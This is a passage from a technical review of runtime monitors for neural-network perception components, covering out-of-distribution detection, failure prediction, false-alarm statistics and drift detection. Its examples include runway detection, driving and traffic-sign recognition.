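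Guérin and colleagues measured this effect with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs. They also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether they counted unfamiliar inputs or errors.

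*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) follows Guérin and colleagues in judging monitors by how well they detect the model's errors. The same algorithm can be used to detect either errors or out-of-distribution inputs, and only the test used to evaluate it differs.

There is still reason to reject unfamiliar inputs that the network might handle correctly, because a correct output may just be luck, and the test score doesn't measure how often the network will be right on such inputs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, describes a match between the input and the intended distribution as an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

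### Training a monitor to predict failures

Developers can also train a second network to recognise inputs that the first one handles badly. This requires examples of failures, which they can produce by degrading good images. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a network that reads speed limit signs with 98% accuracy.

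They added haze and blur to 4,110 images at five strengths each, including zero. Each of the 25 combinations gave a separate data set, for a total of 102,750 images. For haze of strength $\epsilon$ and colour $C$, each pixel $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\,C$$

The researchers then measured the sign reader's accuracy on each data set. They labelled the 15 sets with an accuracy of at least 70% as suitable for normal driving, the seven with an accuracy between 40% and 70% as requiring a lower speed, and the other three as requiring the vehicle to stop or hand over control. A second network learned to assign a single image to one of these three levels with 92% accuracy, compared with 60% for always choosing "normal".

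The result probably overstates how well the monitor would work on a road. The researchers split the degraded images at random, so versions of the same sign almost certainly appeared in both the training and the test data. They also tested the monitor only on the kinds of haze and blur used in training. Because every image in a set has the same label, the monitor estimates how bad the conditions are, not whether a particular output is wrong. In a set with 75% accuracy, all the images are labelled "normal" even though the outputs for a quarter of them are wrong.

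In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) present a monitor meant to recognise when an object detector has missed a person. They label an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person in it, and safe if it found everyone.

The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a foundation model (a large network trained on general data and usable for many tasks). Two smaller trained networks convert these features to two lists of 64 numbers, and the monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between the lists. Training pushes this value up for safe images and down for unsafe ones. Two unrelated lists of this length are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine near 0, so the monitor should reject very strange images. The researchers set the monitor to reject images with a cosine below 0.843, a threshold that rejected 5%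 of the safe images in a validation set.

On 2,693 ordinary photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5%. This second figure excludes people in the rejected images, and the monitor doesn't improve the detector itself. Three monitors based on OOD detection raised the figure to at most 65.5%. Their AUC for separating safe from unsafe images was between 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than guessing, because the missed people were mostly in familiar kinds of images.

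The comparison favours the new monitor because it learned from labelled failures, while the OOD monitors learned only from safe images. A simpler monitor that used the same labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1%. An ordinary classifier that used both sets of features reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining both sets of features with labelled failures, and comparing angles added less than one percentage point.

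The monitor was much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of image. Zimmermann and colleagues tested it with the same threshold on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. On average, the detector found 29.1% of the people without the monitor and 34.2% in the images that the monitor accepted. In bad weather, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, two of the OOD monitors outperformed it. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which gives 85% for new kinds of image as well. Running the monitor's foundation model alongside the detector also adds significant computation.

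### Theoretical limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

A learned failure predictor needs examples of failures, whereas an OOD detector usually learns from familiar inputs alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when such learning is possible. In its setting, a method trains on labelled examples of known classes, then must classify new examples of those classes and flag anything from an unknown class. The paper calls OOD detection learnable for a range of situations if, as the training data grow, the error of a single method approaches the lowest achievable in each of them.

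"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detecting inputs from classes absent from the training data isn't learnable for all situations at once. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same inputs can come from both known and unknown classes. Suppose 20% of familiar images look exactly like 20% of unfamiliar ones. A detector that accepts these images misses 20% of the unfamiliar ones, and a detector that rejects them loses 20% of the familiar ones. The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar images are in operation, which the training data don't show.

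Learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs can fail even when they don't overlap with in-distribution inputs. A million runway images still leave gaps between them, and an image in a gap could show an unusual runway or something else entirely. Fang and colleagues prove that no learning method can succeed in every case without overlap if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector comes from a class of limited complexity, such as typical neural networks of a fixed size.

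For fully connected networks, the problem without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. There are $256^{3072}$ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour, a number with about 7,400 digits.

OOD detection becomes possible when developers narrow the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, OOD detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition requires that, for each familiar distribution, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best possible result on both the familiar inputs and every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration. This is plausible when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones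 in content and style. For example, a cartoon is easier to tell from a runway photograph than a photograph of a taxiway is. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers need different detectors for different situations and should not expect one to work everywhere.

Their theorems concern unknown classes. A runway in fog still belongs to the runway class, so the proofs don't directly cover a change in the weather. Developers face a similar difficulty with changes like this. Testing a monitor on artificial haze shows how often it detects that haze, but not how often it would detect smoke or a dirty lens.

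## What runtime monitors gain and what they cost

A runtime monitor makes a system safer when it rejects a wrong output, but it also rejects some correct ones. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, three monitors together caught about half of the detector's errors, but they also rejected about three correct results for each error they caught.

### Three measures of a monitor

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring these effects as safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. When test images are counted separately, as in the runway experiment, each falls into one of four groups.

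| | Output is wrong | Output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejects it | Safety gain | Availability cost |
| Monitor accepts it | Residual hazard | Usable result |

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are each a share of all test images. Suppose a detector errs on 10 of 100 images, and a monitor rejects 6 of those 10 and 15 of the other 90. The safety gain is then 6%, the residual hazard 4% and the availability cost 15%. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's error rate without a monitor.

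The original definitions apply to whole systems. Safety gain is how much safer the monitor makes the system. Residual hazard is how far the monitored system still falls short of the safety a perfect component would allow, and availability cost is how much less of its task the system completes with the monitor. Calculating exact values would require predicting everything that happens after each output, so engineers estimate them from labelled images or simulations. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures for a monitor in cars.

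Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually reports the area under the curve (AUC). As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the AUC summarises the detection rate against the false alarm rate across all possible thresholds. The AUC doesn't show how the monitor performs at the threshold engineers choose, how common unfamiliar inputs are, or whether the component handles them correctly.

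A monitor that accurately detects unfamiliar situations can still stop many runs that would have succeeded. *VLA-Scope* (2026) tested a network that controls a robot using images and written instructions. A detector separated familiar from unfamiliar situations with an AUC of 0.945. But of the 1,400 runs in unfamiliar situations, 751 succeeded and 649 failed, so even a perfect detector would have stopped more successes than failures. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for changes in layout to 77.5% for changes involving the camera.

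For object detectors, the AUC can also leave out missed objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) examined a common benchmark and found that in one set of unfamiliar images, up to 59% had no detections. The benchmark's scores exclude these images.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small pretrained object detector fast enough for use on board, for 20 more passes through the runway images. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen before. It found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of the boxes it drew were correct. It got 20.2% of the images wrong.

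The researchers then added three of the monitors described in the previous section. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude, another checks four simple image properties, and the third checks whether the network's logits lie inside stored boxes. The last column of the table follows from the published results.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
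|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Logits | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and attitude, logits | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, mostly by rejecting a lot of images. They rejected 40.8% of all images: 9.7% that the detector had handled wrongly and 31.1% that it had handled correctly. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 8.2% that were handled wrongly, instead of 9.7%, so the error rate on accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The logit monitor was the most selective, with 38% of its rejections justified, compared with about 22% for each of the other two.

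Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The monitors mostly catch different errors. However, three monitors that caught errors independently would have reached a combined gain of about 10.2%, so the result doesn't show that each one specialises in errors the others miss.

About half of the availability cost comes from images taken outside the landing cone, where the detector isn't meant to work. Within the cone, the detector was wrong on 19.6% of images. The other two monitors reduced the residual hazard there to 13.2%, at an availability cost of 19.1%. The 19.1% figure is a fairer estimate for an aircraft that stays inside the cone, but it is still high.

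In a second experiment, the researchers altered all 2,212 images by changing the brightness or adding fog, noise or one of two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The position monitor could not detect these changes, because the aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same. The table shows some of the results for the monitor that checks image properties.

| Change to the images | Detector wrong | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected |
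|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 100% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 94.7% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19.4% |

With mild noise, the monitor removed the hazard by rejecting nearly every image, although the detector was right on 68% of them. With strong noise, it rejected every image, but the availability cost was lower because fewer of the detector's results were correct. A low availability cost therefore doesn't mean that the detector remains usable.

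Frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected about as many images as before, so it gave almost no warning of the added errors. The logit monitor did little better on that blur, and it missed 94% of the errors under strong noise.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such changes because they are rare in practice. The declared operating conditions even require a high rejection rate in fog. Noise is a harder case because a slightly faulty camera could make the detector unavailable in good weather.

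They conclude that systems with these monitors are not yet available enough for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the approach, and more capable ones might do better. The figures could also differ for a real camera. But they describe the loss of availability as a major open problem for all three kinds of monitor.

### Unfamiliar inputs as a substitute for errors

The runway experiment measures monitors by the errors they catch, as Guérin and colleagues recommended in their 2023 critique of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Many researchers at the time measured how well monitors separated an ordinary test set from a set of unfamiliar images.

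One experiment paired each of three collections of small images, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers, with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images with small changes calculated to mislead the network. Of the six monitors compared, a box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way when the measure was unfamiliar images caught.

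As mentioned earlier, even a perfect OOD detector typically missed more than 7% of errors when the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes. That figure depends on the artificial mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, and the share missed may be higher in real operation. Suppose a network errs on 6% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If half of all images are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector misses about 6% of the errors. If only 1% are unfamiliar, it misses about 86%, because nearly all the errors then occur on familiar images, which the detector doesn't flag.

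Li and colleagues argue that common methods aren't suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used its features to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. Across 14 larger models, confidence-based monitors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

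The two critiques disagree about ambiguous images. Li and colleagues consider it a mistake to reject a familiar image because the network is unsure of its class, while Guérin and colleagues consider the rejection correct if the network's answer is wrong. A safety engineer has more reason to adopt the second view, since an error on a familiar image can cause as much harm as one on an unfamiliar image.

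Later results also suggest a limit to the critique. In tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, a distance monitor's AUC for predicting missed people rose from 0.54 on ordinary photographs to 0.69 on cartoons, sketches and other unusual images, while the AUC of their own trained failure predictor fell from 0.93 to 0.80. In the runway experiment, the image-property monitor caught more errors than the logit monitor in 14 of the 15 altered test sets. Unfamiliarity therefore predicts error poorly under ordinary conditions, but better when the images change a lot.

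### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

The runway detector was wrong on one image in five. With a much better component, real errors would be rare, and most alarms could be false even with a good monitor. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor catches 95% of the dangerous frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

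$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

or less than 1%. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, of which 3.6 are dangerous on average. The monitor catches about 3.4 of these and raises about 360 false alarms, or one every ten seconds.

A more sensitive monitor would hardly help. Even if it caught every dangerous frame, only 0.99% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well such software can perform.

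People often expect an alarm from an accurate system to be real and forget how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy (*Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, 2024). The AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

A detection rate of 95% with 1% false alarms is also optimistic for many monitors. In *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for small devices detected only 13.6% of images from an unfamiliar collection at a false alarm rate of 1.03%. Some familiar images were difficult for the network and produced the same low confidence as the unfamiliar ones.

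### Combining successive frames

A system can reduce false alarms by reacting only when the monitor flags several frames in a row. In the example, if false alarms on different frames are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At ten frames a second, that is one false reaction about every 28 hours instead of 360 an hour. A danger that lasts three frames triggers a reaction with a probability of 0.95³, or 86%, and one that lasts a full second almost certainly triggers one. Waiting for three frames delays the reaction by at least 0.2 seconds, and the system never reacts to a danger that lasts only one or two frames.

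Successive frames look alike, however, so false alarms tend to come in groups. Suppose 1% of safe frames still cause a false alarm, but after each one the next frame has an 80% chance of causing another. The 360 false alarms an hour then form about 72 groups, and 64% of these last at least three frames, so the system would react falsely about 46 times an hour. Misses also tend to repeat, because a danger that the monitor misses in one frame usually looks much the same in the next.

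How long errors persist depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. Errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by the vehicle's reflective surface continue for as long as the vehicle is in view. Cima and colleagues make a similar distinction for neural networks. An isolated fault may disappear when a few pixels change, but errors are likely to continue while an aircraft is in conditions that the training data barely cover.

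Two monitors with the same residual hazard per frame can leave very different risks of a crash, depending on how long the errors last. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), checks for implausible movement caught more than 95% of brief position errors larger than 0.4 metres in one scenario, but fewer as the errors lasted over more frames. In simulations for *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the overall share of frames with a detection did.

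Longer windows can make even a weak monitor useful. If inputs were independent, then at the detection rates from TERMon, a rule that requires at least five flagged inputs out of 100 would detect 99.9% of windows from the unfamiliar collection and raise a false alarm on 0.4% of familiar ones. But 100 frames take ten seconds, which is too long to wait when a pedestrian steps into the road.

### What must follow an alarm

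The backup that takes over after a rejection can fail too. If it fails in a share $b$ of the cases it receives, the total hazard with a monitor is

$$\text{RH} + b\,(\text{SG} + \text{AC})$$

where SG, RH and AC are the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The monitor makes the system safer only if

$$b < \frac{\text{SG}}{\text{SG} + \text{AC}}$$

The right side is the share of rejections that are justified. For all three runway monitors it is 24%, so the backup could fail in almost a quarter of cases and the system would still be slightly safer. In the example with one dangerous frame in 10,000, the limit is 0.94%, and a backup that fails more often would cause more harm than the monitor prevents. The calculation assumes all failures are equally harmful.

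An aircraft could use satellite navigation as a backup when its runway detector is unavailable. A backup is most useful if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the component it replaces, so a second camera would be a poor choice in fog. If the monitor rejects only one or two frames, the system may not need another sensor, because it can estimate the runway's position from earlier frames and the aircraft's movement.

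A pilot or driver needs time to understand the situation before taking over, so the alarm has to come early. In the Tesla crashes discussed earlier, some warnings came only immediately before impact. But early alarms tend to be less reliable. The failure predictor in *VLA-Scope* had an AUC of 0.69 after ten robot actions and 0.85 after 60. After ten actions, it caught 60% of the failures but also raised alarms on 36% of the successful runs. People who get a false alarm every ten seconds will probably start to ignore the alarms.

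When a monitor detects a problem, a car can brake and a taxiing aircraft can stop. Cima and colleagues describe a system in which a network keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. The monitor can stop the aircraft if navigation sensors show that it is too far from the centreline, if the output of a conventional image-processing program differs greatly from the network's, or if an autoencoder flags the images as unfamiliar. The system's designers don't rely on the autoencoder for safety. But standing still can be dangerous on a runway or a motorway, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all.

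Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues tested safe stops in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and an emergency braking system had to stop the car. They ran the scenario 53 times with different disturbances, such as smoke, rain and sun flare. A monitor stopped the car when the image had too little contrast or when a detected object appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

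| How the researchers judged the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By errors in single frames | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| By collisions and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |

In the simulated drives, the monitor prevented only half of the collisions, although it had seemed to catch most errors with few false alarms when judged frame by frame. It also reduced driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the drive. If each frame has an independent 6.5% chance of a false alarm, the first one comes after about 15 frames on average, and each drive was 220 frames long. A car that could start again after a false alarm would lose less time. The simulation also assumed that the car stops instantly, so it overstates the safety gain on a road.

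Rejecting a correct output can also be dangerous. The same researchers studied a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A network suggests landing areas, and a monitor examines each one at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, which could be above a road. The monitor removed 80.5% of the hazard when landing areas were assessed individually, but only about a third when the assessment considered where the drone would actually land, because the monitor sometimes rejected the only safe area.

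Cima and colleagues conclude that a monitor and a backup can't generally replace evidence that the component itself is safe. Recognising danger may be as hard as the original task, and switching between the component and the backup can introduce new faults. They write that if the monitor has to be very complex, developers can probably build a more reliable system by improving the component instead. Even a perfect monitor would leave the runway detector without a usable result on 20.2% of the test images.

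*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how detecting unfamiliar data can later lead developers to retrain the component and its monitor, and to revise the safety case and the operational design domain (ODD). A single alarm does little to justify these changes when fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real, so developers need evidence from many inputs.

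## Detecting drift across many inputs

A small change that affects every input can be undetectable in any single input but clear in the average of many. Suppose the brightness of runway images averages 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and a dirty lens darkens every image by 2 points. A single image with a brightness of 48 is ordinary. But the average of 1,000 independent images has a standard error of 0.32 points, so an average of 48 is more than six standard errors below 50. If the 1,000 images come from ten landings and brightness barely varies within a landing, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so an average of 48 is less than one standard error below 50.

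Drift is a sudden or gradual change in the data over time. To detect it, engineers can collect many inputs and compare them with the training data, or add up evidence as each input arrives.

### How SafeML compares recent inputs with the training data

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, use statistical distances between samples to monitor a classifier in operation. Their method works as follows:

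1. Before deployment, developers store the distribution of each feature for each class in the training data.
2. In operation, the system collects inputs in a buffer until it has enough for a reliable comparison.
3. The classifier sorts these inputs into classes, because their correct labels are unknown. The monitor then calculates the distribution of each feature within each class.
4. The monitor calculates the distance between the stored and new distributions, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance or a similar measure.
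5. If the distance is below a threshold, the system accepts the classifier's outputs. If it is slightly above, the system can collect more data. If it is far above, the system hands over to a person or another fallback.

SafeML needs neither labels nor access to the classifier's internals. However, it evaluates a whole buffer of images at once, so it can't replace a monitor that checks single images. Developers also have to choose the buffer size and the threshold.

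### The traffic sign experiments

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, choose the buffer size with a power analysis, which calculates how many inputs a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. They measure the difference with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation. By a common formula, a test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

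$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

inputs from each group. A difference of 0.4 requires about 98 inputs, and half that difference requires four times as many.

For a classifier that had to recognise safe, moderate and dangerous driving in a simulator, the power analysis gave a sample size of at most 91 inputs. The researchers multiplied this by 1.3 as a margin and used 120, which is four seconds of data at 30 frames per second. They then tested whether SafeML could tell batches with 80% correct outputs from batches with no correct outputs. Even on this easy task, the balance of true and false alarms was much worse for dangerous driving than for moderate driving.

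For a second experiment, they trained a network on photographs of German traffic signs. It was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so they excluded one type of sign from training and accuracy fell to 97.5%. With enough images, the distance to the training data completely separated groups of misclassified images from groups of correctly classified ones. But no group mixed the two, and most of the errors came from the excluded sign. At 97.5% accuracy, a buffer of 50 images collected on the road would contain about one error on average, which would hardly change the distance.

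In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) replace the formula with repeated trials. They randomly draw groups of correctly classified and misclassified images and check whether the test accepts the correctly classified groups and rejects the misclassified ones. They increase the group size until the test succeeds in every trial. The resulting group size was 140 for the driving data and 50 for the traffic signs.

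They then added frost and fog to the traffic signs, which lowered accuracy to about 64%. With the KS distance, a threshold tuned for SafeML rejected no batches and missed 104 bad ones. A curve that converts the distance to an expected error rate did better, rejecting 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missing 15 bad ones. The comparison is rough, because the two results imply different numbers of bad batches, and the researchers had fitted the curve to the same kinds of corruption. On two kinds of blur that they hadn't used for fitting, and with a looser limit on the error rate, the curve rejected 13 batches, five of them wrongly, and missed no bad ones.

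SafeML's developers also tried it on a network that detects people. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* reports that corrupted images were further from the training data than ordinary test images on every distance measure. This shows that SafeML can detect such corruption, but it doesn't show how many people the network would miss.

### Why a test repeated every hour ends in false alarms

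False alarms add up over repeated tests just as they do over many features. If engineers test each hour's data separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, they should expect 1.2 false alarms a day. The probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%, in the first day and 99.98% in the first week.

Adding each hour's data to all the earlier data slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't prevent it. Successive tests share most of their data, so their results are similar, but random fluctuations eventually cross any fixed significance threshold. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated repeating a test at the 10% level after every new value. The share of runs with a false alarm soon rose above 10%.

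Engineers can avoid this by making each test stricter than the last. For a total false alarm probability of $\delta$, they can run test $i$ at level $6\delta/(\pi^2 i^2)$, because these levels never add up to more than $\delta$, however long testing continues. With $\delta$ = 5%, the level after one week of hourly tests is about one in a million. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections greatly reduce the tests' power, because they don't account for how much data successive tests share.

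### A conformal test martingale

A sequential test lets engineers check the evidence after every input without such corrections. One example is the conformal test martingale, which *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

Like the autoencoder monitor, this monitor gives each new input a conformal p-value, but it breaks ties between scores at random and then adds the new score to the stored ones. The score can be the difference between the predicted and the correct value. A small p-value means the input is unusual. If every ordering of the data is equally likely, as with independent inputs from one distribution, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

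The monitor starts with a capital of $M_0 = 1$ and updates it after each p-value:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \varepsilon_t\,(p_t - 0.5)\bigr)$$

The monitor has to choose $\varepsilon_t$ from −1, 0 and 1 before it calculates $p_t$. Choosing −1 is a bet on a small p-value, which multiplies the capital by $1.5 - p_t$. If nothing has changed, this factor averages exactly 1, so no betting strategy can expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches a threshold $c$:

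$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

An alarm at $c$ = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitor runs.

In the following invented run, the monitor always bets on small p-values, and the data change after the second input.

| Input | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
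| 4 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 3.44 |

No single p-value here would justify an alarm. If all later p-values were 0.10, the capital would pass 100 at the 17th input.

Always making the same bet works poorly over long periods. While nothing changes, the capital typically shrinks by about 4% per input, so only about 0.01 is left after 100 inputs. A change that would otherwise trigger an alarm after 14 inputs would then need 28 to trigger one. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by dividing the capital between the three values of $\varepsilon$ and moving some of it between them at each step, so part of the capital is not at risk.

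Like the earlier tests, the martingale loses its guarantee if neighbouring inputs resemble each other, as images from one landing do.

### Detecting harm instead of any change

A conformal martingale can also raise an alarm about a harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. They calculate an upper limit $U$ for the error rate on held-out data and a lower limit $L_t$ for the average error rate in operation, which remains valid however often they update it. They raise an alarm when

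$$L_t > U + \epsilon$$

In one simulation with 1,000 held-out examples, the upper limit was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. If the measured error rate were 10%, an alarm would require a lower limit above about 17.5%.

They also tested a network on altered images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only shifting the digits sideways consistently triggered alarms, although to a person it looks like the mildest alteration. The test did not require information about what kind of change had occurred. It does require correct answers for at least some inputs in operation, though these can arrive late.

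Prinster and colleagues instead adapt the martingale. When a separate martingale that uses only the inputs detects a shift, their method starts estimating importance weights and recalculates the p-values with them. It raises an alarm only if the weighted p-values still look wrong. In an experiment with survey data on medical spending, the researchers changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the correct value at least 90% of the time, as intended. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not.

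The two martingales also help identify the cause. If only the one that uses correct answers raises an alarm, concept shift is the likely cause. If both do, the diagnosis is a change in the inputs too extreme for weighting to correct. This rule would give the wrong diagnosis if a concept shift occurred together with a change in the inputs.

### False alarms and delay

Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. If every p-value after the change is 0.10, the betting rule above raises an alarm after 9 inputs at a threshold of 20, 14 at 100 and 21 at 1,000. Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000 cuts the allowed false alarm probability from 5% to 0.1% and delays the alarm by only 12 inputs.

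The size of the change has a much larger effect. If the change only spreads the p-values evenly between 0 and 0.8 instead of between 0 and 1, reaching 100 takes about 64 inputs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in loss for a test that tracks a model's average loss.

A 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm is strict for a system that runs for years. Engineers can instead require a long average time before the first false alarm. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the growth in capital since each possible starting time and raises an alarm when the total reaches $c$. If nothing changes, the first false alarm comes after at least $c$ inputs on average. For a hospital with 100 patients a day, a threshold of 20,000 gives an average of at least 200 days before the first false alarm.

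Prinster and colleagues compared the delays for concept shifts in three data sets. The table gives the average number of inputs between the change and the alarm, for the weighted martingale and for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method of tracking errors.

| Data | Martingale, 1% limit | Error tracking, 1% limit | Martingale, 20,000 inputs on average | Error tracking, 20,000 inputs on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
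| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was three to five times faster under the strict limit, but had little or no advantage on two of the three data sets under the looser limit. Both methods received the correct answer after every input, which is rare in practice.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for labels by using a second model to guess the missing ones. Suppose the guesses imply that the monitored model is wrong on 8% of the unlabelled inputs and 7% of the labelled ones, but its true error rate on the labelled inputs is 12%. The guesses understate that rate by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled inputs is 13%. A poor second model makes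 this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the labelled inputs are a random sample.

In their image experiment, each step supplied one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones, and the noise in the images gradually increased. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760. A method that used only the labelled inputs raised one at about step 800, and a method that used no labels never did. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a safety monitor. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

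### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some monitors have to work without new labels. They estimate accuracy from the model's confidence or from disagreement between models, and each approach relies on an assumption that unlabelled data can't confirm.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier's confidence to estimate its accuracy on a new data set. Developers take 12 signals from the classifier's outputs, such as its highest class probability, and train a simple model on labelled held-out data to convert them to the probability that an output is correct. The average of these probabilities over the new data set is the estimated accuracy. A statistical test then assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. The filter returns "suitable" if the test rejects this assumption and "inconclusive" otherwise. This suits conformance checking better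 than a test that assumes the data sets match, because too little data can't lead to approval by default.

In nearly 29,000 experiments with satellite images, the filter approved none of the roughly 8,400 data sets on which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points. It did approve some data sets with smaller drops, although the margin was zero.

The filter relies on its probabilities staying calibrated on the new data, which they generally don't under label shift. In the earlier example of a sepsis alarm based on one blood marker, a confidence-based estimate gives an error rate of 18% whatever caused the rise in high marker values. That is correct under covariate shift, but under label shift the true rate is 13%.

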